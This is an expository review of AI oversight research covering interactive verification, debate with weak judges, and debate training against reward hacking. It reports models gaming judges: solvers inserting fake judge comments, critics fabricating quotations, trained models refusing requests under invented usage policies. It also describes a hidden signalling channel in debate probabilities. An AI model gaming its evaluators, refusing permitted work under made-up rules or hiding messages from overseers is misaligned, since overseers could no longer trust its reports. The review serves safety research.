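The honest AI's work grows in proportion to the size of the procedure, while the number of human queries grows only with 1/ε. The verifier has to process the procedure's description once, which takes about as long as running the procedure, and can then reuse the result for many inputs. The guarantee needs no cryptography and holds even against an AI with unlimited computing power.

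However, rewinding fails if the AI can store anything outside the saved state. A model that can write to a file, message another model or read a clock might work out what happened before the rewind. For an agent with tools, the verifier would have to restore the whole virtual machine.

Debate can use snapshots too. In the 2025 proposal for handling systematic human errors, Irving takes a snapshot of the critic and resets it before each question about which human judgments it would overwrite, so the critic can't adjust its choices as the debate develops.

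### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tried the protocol with a classifier in place of human judgment. Like the one in the 2018 debate experiment, it guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. For each of 50 images, the procedure ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views to get a yes or no answer on whether each view showed, say, a 7. The result was yes if more than half of the answers were yes.

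| Views in the procedure | Views the verifier checked (median) | Time to run the procedure directly | Verifier's time, as a multiple of that | Prover's time, as a multiple of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| About 1 million (2<sup>20</sup>) | 76 | 0.24 ms | 4.0 | 65 |
| About 4 million (2<sup>22</sup>) | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.2 | 61 |
| About 17 million (2<sup>24</sup>) | 78 | 3.8 ms | 0.39 | 59 |
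| About 67 million (2<sup>26</sup>) | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 | 59 |

The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million views. The number of checks hardly changed because the median ε stayed near 31% at every size. With that much robustness, 77 random checks reduce the chance of missing a lie to about one in two trillion.

These timings understate how much time the protocol could save if people made the judgments. The researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so looking one up took less than a billionth of a second. At two minutes per judgment, 80 checks would take a person under three hours, while 67 million would take more than two million hours.

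The test didn't need a prover, because the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views on its own, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. A prover is useful when the procedure does something more complicated with the answers or when later questions depend on earlier ones, and neither was true here. They also selected images with a clear margin and calculated ε for each one from the complete set of answers, which a real overseer wouldn't have. They report only runs with honest provers, so the evidence that the method protects against cheating comes from the mathematical proof.

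A second experiment measured how much time rewinding saves on an ordinary computation without human judgments. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than the prover in Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system. One reason is that a lower level of security is enough when a cheating prover gets only one attempt and the verifier sees it. With Flock, a cheating prover can keep trying in private until it finds a false proof that passes.

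### What open-ended reasoning would require

Both papers assume that the verifier has a complete description of the procedure as a circuit of simple logical operations and calls to human judgment. Guan and colleagues give the example of training a model to decide from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. Someone would first have to specify how the procedure chooses its questions and how the answers combine into a verdict. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks that nobody can describe this way. Neither paper tests a language model's open-ended reasoning.

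The honest AI also has to predict every human judgment correctly, whereas the prover in the digit test could look up all the answers. One wrong prediction in the sample leads to rejection, so an AI that mispredicts 2% of judgments would pass 90 checks only 16% of the time. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but it would then need roughly 800 checks to tell an error rate of 2% from one of 5% with 99% reliability.

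### The case for debate

If one debater is truthful, debate can handle fragile questions that random checks can't. In the example with one illegal contract, an honest critic that has read all the contracts can identify the illegal one, and the lawyer can confirm this in two minutes. The lawyer doesn't have to know beforehand which of the two AIs is honest. Doubly-efficient debate extends this to any procedure that people can judge step by step, provided they answer consistently.

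Supporters of debate also argue for truthfulness rather than assuming it. In Buhl and colleagues' safety case, the first claim a developer must defend is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither AI could gain much by changing its strategy. At such an equilibrium, if honesty is the best strategy, a model has a reason to expose lies whatever its other goals. But this claim is hard to establish. Even if a developer sees that further training no longer improves either AI, there may be a better dishonest strategy that training never tried.

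Debate sometimes still requires robustness. The protocol behind that safety case is meant for arguments too large to write out, and it requires those arguments to be stable.

A developer could add random checks to any debate in which the defender writes out the whole argument. If 5% of the judgments are wrong and both AIs stay silent about them, because they collude or share a blind spot, 90 checks have a 99% chance of catching at least one error. But the same checks would almost certainly miss a single decisive error among 10,000 judgments.

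## Weak judges on code and logic: when a critic helps

Theorems about debate assume that the judge can tell a good objection from a bad one. A real judge may not be able to, especially when the debaters are better at the task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests this with language models in every role, on problems whose answers a program can check.

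### Five pairs of models

In each pair of models, the stronger one answered a problem and the weaker one judged whether the answer was correct. The code problems were 976 programming-contest tasks from CodeContests+, where a correct program must pass hidden tests. The logic problems were the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one colored grid turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

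The judge always saw the problem and the answer. What else it saw depended on the protocol:

- Answer alone: nothing else.
- One-sided defense (the paper calls it "consultancy"): two speeches by the defender in favor of its answer.
- One critique: the critic's opening assessment.
- Full debate: the critic's assessment, then two speeches each from the defender and the critic.

The critic was a second copy of the defender's model. It could agree or disagree with the answer and won by being right, so neither side had to argue for something it believed was false.

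The researchers left out mathematics because, in pilot debates, models often reached the right final answer through illogical steps. A judge that spotted the bad step and rejected the answer would have been marked wrong. Faulty answer keys had already caused trouble in the group's earlier work on BigCodeBench, another set of coding problems, where debate raised the judge's false acceptance rate to 90%, compared with 30% when the judge saw only the answer. The researchers blame the benchmark, because their audit found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks, including a test that required three files to have the same name.

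### Macro-F1 and the main result

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the answers are right. The largest Qwen model solves about 74% of the code problems, so a judge that accepted everything would be 74% accurate and useless. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1. For right answers, F1 is

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of right answers accepted, b the number of wrong answers accepted and c the number of right answers rejected. For wrong answers, a becomes the number of wrong answers rejected and the rest stays the same. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.85 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

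| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone | Debate's gain in macro-F1 over a one-sided defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points, not significant |

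With only 120 puzzles, the gains for Gemini and Opus are uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus runs from about 6 to 26 points.

About half of the gain from debate for the larger Qwen pair came from a weak baseline. The judge had instructions to treat the defender's arguments as biased and to construct its own tests. In one case, both debaters correctly called a program sound, but the judge overruled them by inventing a bug that a line of the program explicitly prevents. With simpler instructions, the judge's macro-F1 after a one-sided defense rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score after a debate hardly changed, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. But the simpler instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, and debate still didn't help it.

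The error counts show where debate helped. The percentages below are approximate because the samples differ slightly between protocols.

| Pair | Wrong answers accepted: alone / one-sided defense / debate | Right answers rejected: alone / one-sided defense / debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 65% / 61% / 33% | 6% / 5% / 5% |
| Gemini | 36% / 49% / 22% | 17% / 1% / 0% |
| Opus | 40% / 70% / 47% | 35% / 4% / 1% |

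On the puzzles, a one-sided defense helped the judge recognize right answers but also led it to accept many wrong ones. Adding a critic prevented many of these errors. For Opus, though, debate led to slightly more false acceptances than showing the judge the answer alone, and its only advantage was that the judge accepted more right answers. Whether debate reduces false acceptance therefore depends on what it is compared with. Even with debate at its best, the judge accepted more than a fifth of the wrong answers, which is far too many for a safety decision.

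### What separated success from failure

The debaters in all five pairs were better at judging answers than at producing them, but debate made no difference in two of the pairs. So this advantage, a common argument for debate, can't be enough to make debate help. Elasky and colleagues propose that, for debate to help, the critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone, and the judge must test the critic's point instead of repeating it.

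| Pair | Errors, judge alone | Errors, critic | Errors, judge after debate | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking: one-sided defense / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 22% | 11% | 12% | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini | 24% | 9% | 8% | 88% / 91% |
| Opus | 37% | 22% | 19% | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss | 17% | 20% | 17% | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / 4B | 25% | 24% | 22% | 67% / 53% |

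In the three successful pairs, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge alone, and debate brought the judge's error rate close to the critic's. In the other two, the critic had little or nothing to add. Those judges also checked less themselves and summarized the debaters' arguments more once a critic appeared.

The evidence for the critic's advantage is fairly good for only five pairs. When the 122B model replaced the 35B Qwen judge, making the judge as strong as the critic, debate's gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Macro-F1 after debate stayed at about 0.84, but the stronger judge did nearly as well without a critic.

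The evidence that the judge's own checking helps is weaker. No judge paired with a superior critic merely repeated its verdicts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of having a superior critic. A judge that copied every verdict of the Qwen critic would have had an 11% error rate, slightly lower than that of the judge that checked. Checking should matter most when the critic is careless or dishonest, and these critics had no incentive to deceive.

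### The star-shaped tree

In one code problem, the task is to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. (A node's subtree is the node and everything below it.) The smallest possible sum comes from a star, in which every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has 1, for a total of 2n − 1. The defender's program rejects only sums below n as too small. For n = 3 and s = 3, it outputs "Yes" and a tree whose sum is 5.

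When the judge saw only the answer, it traced the three sample inputs and a trivial case with two nodes, filled in a table of check marks, and accepted the program. The program passes 4 of the 10 hidden tests. In the debate, the critic based its argument on the star. The judge then worked out the bound again itself, traced the case n = 3, s = 3, and rejected the program.

The critic was not especially careful. Its initial review had approved the program's output for n = 2 and s = 2, though the smallest sum for two nodes is 3. The objection helped because it took a few lines of arithmetic to confirm.

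A critique can also help a judge reach the right verdict when the critic reached the wrong one. In one of the Opus puzzles, the critic considered the objection that the answer contained the input grid twice, dropped it and endorsed the answer. The judge returned to the objection, found that the input appeared exactly once in every example, and rejected the answer, which had 165 wrong cells out of 400.

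### The dispute over n = 0

The paper's main example of failure comes from the gpt-oss pair. The problem, from the contest site Codeforces, is to find how many points on an infinite grid must be blocked so that no point within distance n of the origin connects to a point farther away. According to Elasky and colleagues, the defender's program prints 4 for n = 0, where the right answer is 1. They say the critic pointed this out, but the judge dismissed the objection by inventing a special case that the program doesn't contain. Their summary for a general audience, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives the same example.

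The full transcript in the paper's appendix contradicts it. The program does have a special case for n = 0, where it prints 1. The critic had misread the program as printing 4n, so the judge was right to dismiss the objection.

But the program is wrong. For n above 0, it prints four times the smallest power of two that is at least n. That matches the three sample answers of 4, 8 and 16, but for n = 4 it prints 16 when the answer is 20. The judge tried n = 10, where the program prints 64 and the right answer is 56, but took 64 as the expected answer because the defender's formula gives 64.

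The critic reached the right verdict for a false reason, and the judge tested the program against the defender's formula instead of the problem. This is a better example of a critic with nothing useful to offer than of a judge ignoring good advice. It also lowers confidence in the figures on how often judges did their own checking, because Claude Opus labeled the transcripts for those figures and people had not yet checked a sample of the labels.

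Scoring by verdict alone would count this critic as correct. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe that most oversight experiments test whether judges reach the right verdict, and few test whether they found the error. Their datasets include expert descriptions of each error so that researchers can measure both.

### One critique or several rounds

Removing all the speeches after the critic's opening made almost no difference. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with one critique as with a full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 was 0.85 with one critique and 0.83 with the full debate.

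The likely reason is that these problems are short. A critic can read the whole answer at once, so it doesn't need several rounds to narrow it down. A counterexample or a missed bound fits in a single message, and after that, further speeches mostly repeat each side's position. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also found that the number of turns made no significant difference, and suggest that their grade-school mathematics problems may have been too simple to need more.

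Later rounds may be more useful in training, where debaters adapt to the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker.

With one critique, the protocol closely resembles a checking pass like OSVerify's. The critic proposes errors and the judge validates them. The protocol also has the same weakness, because a flaw the critic misses usually gets through. The critics in the three successful pairs endorsed 22% to 51% of the wrong answers. These experiments support having one model look for errors and another confirm them, but they don't test whether a judge can settle a dispute over an argument too long to read, which is debate's main claimed advantage.

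### Debate and a checker at equal compute

No published experiment appears to have compared debate with a trained checker on the same compute budget. Elasky and colleagues ran a partial control on the two Qwen pairs. Two independent defenders each wrote and defended an answer, which gave the judge more text but no critic. Macro-F1 changed by 2.1 points for the larger pair, within the noise, and fell by 5.6 for the smaller one, so extra text alone doesn't explain debate's gain.

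A fair test would have to match the paper's token counts, which are per problem for the larger Qwen pair and exclude the tokens used to write the answer.

| Protocol | Tokens | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 21,100 | 0.66 |
| One-sided defense | 38,000 | 0.69 |
| One critique | 30,600 | 0.85 |
| Full debate | 60,300 | 0.83 |

With the budget for a full debate, a developer could have the judge read the answer almost three times, or get nearly two critiques. Both are natural alternatives to compare with debate, but the researchers tested neither. A second critique seems more promising, since the same judge tends to make the same mistakes each time it votes.

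Another comparison suggests that instructions can matter as much as the protocol. The 122B Qwen model had a macro-F1 of 0.80 when it judged the answer alone. Its agree-or-disagree verdicts as a critic of the same answer work out to about 0.86, and the weaker judge scored 0.85 with that critique. Asking the stronger model for a critique and taking its verdict would have worked as well as debate, so the weaker judge is useful when the developer doesn't trust the stronger model to report honestly.

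A proper test would train a checker and a critic from the same model on the same labeled answers, give each the same number of tokens, and compare false acceptances at a fixed rate of false rejections. Some of the arguments would need to be too long for the judge to read in full, because otherwise the two methods would be nearly the same.

### Human judges

The best-known experiments with human judges are in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about passages that only the debaters could read, though the debaters could quote from them. In both studies, judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that many errors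 with a single human adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

These results support debate less than they seem to. The single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge could do better in a debate just because someone was always arguing for the right one. Debate's advantage also shrank when the judge could read the passage, which suggests that the debaters mainly helped people find evidence.

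Elasky and colleagues avoid the unfair baseline by letting the defender argue for its own answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also object to this approach, because the result then depends on today's models being mostly honest. In their trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A protocol in which the judge believes whatever the AI says would score very well with such a model but offer no protection against a dishonest one. Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much higher an AI scores when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. On 100 grade-school problems, debate did best by this measure, and a single adviser who could talk with the judge did worse than no adviser.

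Recent studies with human judges are scarce. Recchia and colleagues studied freelancers who worked without an opposing AI. The most relevant experiment is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), which used questions requiring expertise about 10 scientific and technological discoveries. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Judges who started out less confident gained more, and those who were highly confident afterward were more often right.

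That is encouraging, but people were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The comparison is with their own earlier beliefs, so a good explanation from one AI might have helped just as much. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this result is no evidence of a carryover. The finding in the title, that weaker AI judges did not correct themselves, conflicts with the results for three of Elasky and colleagues' five pairs. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model can trace a program line by line but can't easily test a claim about an unfamiliar discovery.

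### Wider capability gaps

The five judges were at most moderately weaker than their debaters at checking answers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rate both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A player rated d points below its opponent has an expected score of

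1 / (1 + 10<sup>d/400</sup>),

so a 400-point gap gives the weaker player about one win in eleven. General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular oversight game, however. In their model, a player's rating in the game stays flat while the player is too weak to do the task at all, rises with general ability, and levels off once the player has mastered the task.

They applied this to nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which can then oversee an even stronger one. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in their debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% in a game about finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

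Debate succeeds much more often than the alternatives but still fails almost half the time. The exact percentages depend on the games and on how the curves extend to stronger models, but the direction of the result qualifies what Elasky and colleagues found. A critic that is better than the judge can help more, but if the judge is too much weaker, it may not be able to tell whether the critic is right.

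### What a correct verdict leaves open

All these experiments score the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that even when every statement in a debate is accurate and the verdict is right, the debate can still lead the judge to believe other things that suit the debater. A debater usually has many honest ways to win, and can choose among them based on what else each would lead the judge to believe.

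Suppose two AIs debate whether a company should release a new model, and the right answer is no. The AI arguing against release knows of five real flaws, and any two would be enough to win. It could pick the two that make a particular safety team look careless, so that managers trust that team less in the next dispute. Because both flaws are real, its opponent has no false statement to attack, and the judge still reaches the correct verdict.

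Holland and colleagues describe such a debater as maximizing

Φ + λΨ,

where Φ is its success at the assigned task, Ψ measures some other effect of the conversation, and λ is how much it cares about that effect. It considers only strategies that keep Φ above an acceptable level. Training that rewards winning puts pressure on Φ and leaves Ψ free.

The worked case uses the version of doubly-efficient debate that draws each human answer at random with the probability the defender states. Even for the most robust procedures, a challenge succeeds only if the stated probability is off by at least about 1/600. The defender can use this tolerance to send a message.

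Suppose a debate involves a million judgments on which people split evenly. The defender can signal the answer to an unrelated question by stating 50.1% every time for "yes" or 49.9% every time for "no". Both are within the tolerance. The record will contain about 501,000 or 499,000 yeses, and someone who knew what to look for could read the signal correctly about 98% of the time. Holland and colleagues show that the information conveyed grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the bias, until the whole message has been sent.

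One proposal is to have the critic also look for small errors that persist in one direction over many rounds. This makes more work for the verifier and limits only this kind of signal. An AI could still choose which true flaws to mention.

The mathematics shows that the opportunity exists, but not that current models use it or that a pattern spread over a million draws would influence a human judge. Selective emphasis seems the more practical danger, and it isn't confined to debate, since a checker also chooses what to mention in a written report. A checker that returns only "pass" or "reject" can convey at most one bit, but it gives the overseer no reasons to examine.

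## Training with debate: Google DeepMind's test against a judge alone

Training is a harder test of a judge than one-off verdicts, because the model learns to repeat whatever the judge wrongly rewards. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge accept it whether or not it is correct. A test on 1,000 answers would hardly show the problem. But if each training step raises the odds of the phrase by 10%, half of the model's answers will contain it after about 73 steps.

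Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a judge's test score does little to predict how reliable the judge will be in training. They trained small judges to imitate the scores of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then used those judges to train other models. On a fixed test set, judges that reasoned before scoring did only slightly better than judges that didn't. In training, the non-reasoning judges soon gave rising scores to answers that gpt-oss-120b rated lower and lower.

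The stronger model rated the models trained with reasoning judges highly, but only because they had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then praise the refusal as appropriate. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, judged one such model's creative writing better than Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

Adding a critic might make such tricks harder to learn. Elasky and colleagues had shown only that critics can help judges when none of the models is being trained. Guan and Hou had trained very small models with prover-estimator debate, but the models learned almost nothing.

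### The experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a larger test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict supplies the reward. They trained a solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge was frozen, so it couldn't adapt to the solver's tricks. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

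The researchers compared four ways of rewarding a solution:

- Judge alone: the judge reads the solution and decides whether the final answer is right.
- One critique: a critic argues against the solution before the judge decides.
- Critique and rebuttal: the solver also replies to the critic.
- True answers: a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and no judge takes part.

The researchers measured accuracy against the true answers in every version, but used those answers as a reward only in the last one. That version shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect feedback.

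The same model played solver and critic under different instructions, and each role had reasoning that its opponent and the judge could not see. The judge voted eight times on every solution. The solver's reward was its share of the votes and the critic received the rest, so a 6–2 vote for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Critiques and rebuttals had limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them.

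In a blog post about the experiment, the team explains that developers would use only the solver's first answer after training. The critic is therefore allowed to lie, as long as the solver learns to answer correctly.

### Measuring the judge

To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

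TP and FN count the right answers the judge accepts and rejects, while FP and TN count the wrong answers it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. The researchers treat a fall in MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

The table gives three invented judges, each of which sees 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | MCC |
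|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 630 | 60 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Too easily persuaded by the solver | 690 | 240 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Too easily persuaded by the critic | 350 | 30 | 62% | 0.38 |

The second judge accepts 93% of the answers, compared with 69% for the first, so the solver's reward goes up. The share of correct verdicts falls by only 12 points, but MCC falls by half. MCC also falls for the third judge, which makes the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers.

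### What the critic changed

With the judge alone, the solver's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's MCC held steady for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the judge alone.

The 45% share is a rough figure. Only one run used the true answers, and the share would be 23% if debate's real peak were 73.7%, the bottom of its 95% interval. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

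They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points. That seems right, because a developer who doesn't have the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then.

Some of the delay in reward hacking may reflect slower learning. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The three runs with the judge alone differed only in their random seed, so none of them tests this explanation.

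The solver's behavior is better evidence that the critic mattered. With the judge alone, the solver learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't learn to insert such comments, even long after its accuracy had leveled off.

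Tricks of this kind carry over easily to new problems. When the reward came from the true answers, it rose much more on the training problems than on held-out ones, but when it came from the judge, the difference was small. The researchers suggest that a weakness in the judge is much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a model could learn a trick from a handful of problems where it works and then use it everywhere, so removing most of those problems from the training set wouldn't help much.

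Two remedies that didn't use a critic failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions sped up reward hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell more steeply.

### Weaker judges and an extra round

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve problems itself. This judge failed very quickly on its own. A critique slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. Accuracy was lowest with the judge alone, higher with a critique, and highest when a rebuttal was added. With a critique and a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a solver nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge had trained with a critique. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal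 in preliminary runs, probably because one critique already kept its verdicts reliable.

The debates were poor. In debates before the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with accusations and text in capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to mathematical details when there was a rebuttal, so allowing one seems to have limited the damage from the critic's false claims.

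In another test, the instructions told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it complied, and sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. Accuracy also recovered with the judge alone, so the recovery isn't an advantage of debate. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild, and an instruction is far easier to train away than a goal that a model has learned and conceals.

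### When the critic fools the judge

In preliminary runs without word limits, the judge favored long critiques, so the critic gave longer and longer speeches until it won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training with current models to fail in similar ways unless developers restrict the players.

This is because the critic is rewarded only for votes against the solution, so it gains nothing by confirming a right answer. In most runs it was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and approve correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about things like whether the numbers in a problem should be real or complex.

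The critic also has the advantage of moving second, so it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the solver has to write something that will survive any attack. This is partly deliberate, because it pushes the solver to write convincing solutions. But if the critic wins whether or not the answer is right, training doesn't reward the solver for getting the mathematics right.

Limits of up to 150 words prevented this collapse. At 150 words, the critic became more emphatic and occasionally dominated, but accuracy remained stable. However, a word limit may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. A hundred words are plenty to point out that a step divides by zero, but may not be enough to explain why a theorem doesn't apply.

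A separate experiment suggests that the judge was a bigger obstacle than the critic's ability. The researchers froze the solver and trained the critic with the true answers. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

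### Why other experiments came out differently

In a concurrent experiment by another team, the critic did mislead the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge in the main test was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems were easier than DeepMind's. The solver's accuracy rose, but the judge rejected more and more correct answers as the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When the critic had two speeches, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and attack it in the second, after the solver's last chance to reply.

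The solver was able to improve while the judge got worse because training compares several solutions to the same problem, so the judge only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 5% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, right answers still get more reward on average. However, this training signal is weak, and it disappears if the critic wins every time.

Kenton and colleagues think the other team had worse trouble because its model had almost mastered the problems before training, which led the team to restrict its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind's solver and critic both had more left to learn. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because DeepMind's own critic took over in a similar way when it had no word limit, despite harder problems and stronger models. Since 768 tokens is several times as long as the 150-word limit, the length of the critiques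 may matter more than the difficulty of the problems.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied debate in 2026 without training any models. For each question, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. A weaker model judged them, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each side submitted its most persuasive attempt out of n random draws. With N solutions, the chance of selecting the one that ranks i-th from the bottom is

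(i/N)<sup>n</sup> − ((i − 1)/N)<sup>n</sup>.

One draw from 50 solutions has a 2% chance of including the judge's favorite, and ten draws have an 18% chance. Drawing more solutions therefore imitates the pressure of training. This cost about $500 per question when the researchers also generated rebuttals.

The results on 28 questions partly matched DeepMind's. With the judge alone, more selection lowered accuracy on programming problems, and adding a critic countered this. A rebuttal helped further on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on Lean proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference overall.

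This last result seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which a frozen critic did no better than no critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded from those runs that the critic must train alongside the solver. The difference may come from Arcadia's method, which selects solutions separately for each question. A solver in real training could learn one trick that beats the same frozen critic on every question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such tricks, and its sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critiques.

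One of Arcadia's examples also shows that an effective critique need not be accurate. The problem asks how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree-shaped network. The program under review uses a wrong formula, which gives 6 moves for a center with two neighbors. One critique included a calculation that also gave 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique put the correct number at 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

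The correct number is 5. The first move reaches one neighbor, the second returns to the center, and reaching the other neighbor takes three more moves on average. The judge reached the right verdict but accepted a false calculation. A critic trained on such verdicts would learn that it can persuade the judge by stating a number confidently, whether or not the number is correct.

### What scoring final answers leaves untested

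In all of DeepMind's runs, the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right. A solution that reached the correct number through a broken argument was therefore supposed to win, even if the critic exposed the broken step. Results from Guo and colleagues suggest that such solutions may be common.

The rule also removes much of debate's theoretical advantage, since checking one disputed step no longer settles the question. A judge that confirms a step is false still doesn't know whether the final answer is wrong, and may have to solve the problem itself to find out. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

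The experiment therefore doesn't show whether debate training would teach a model to write the sound proofs an overseer would need for research problems. It also doesn't include arguments too long for the judge to read. A fairly small change would address the first gap. The researchers could train on proof problems, tell the judge to reject any proof with a serious error, and have experts grade a sample of proofs throughout training without using those grades as rewards.

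For tasks with no clear right answer, the DeepMind team suggests using a more powerful model's verdicts in place of ground truth. Liu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their trained models fooled the model used for this purpose. Human graders would have to check at least some of the stronger model's verdicts.

### Training the checker against a deceptive prover

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions, and judges became about 4% more accurate. Because the debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, the experiment measured whether training made debates more informative, not whether it improved a model's own answers.

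At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained the checker instead of adding a critic. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, and repeated two stages:

1. Train a small checker to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. Train a larger model to write solutions in two roles. The "helpful" prover earns reward for right solutions that convince the checker, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convince it.

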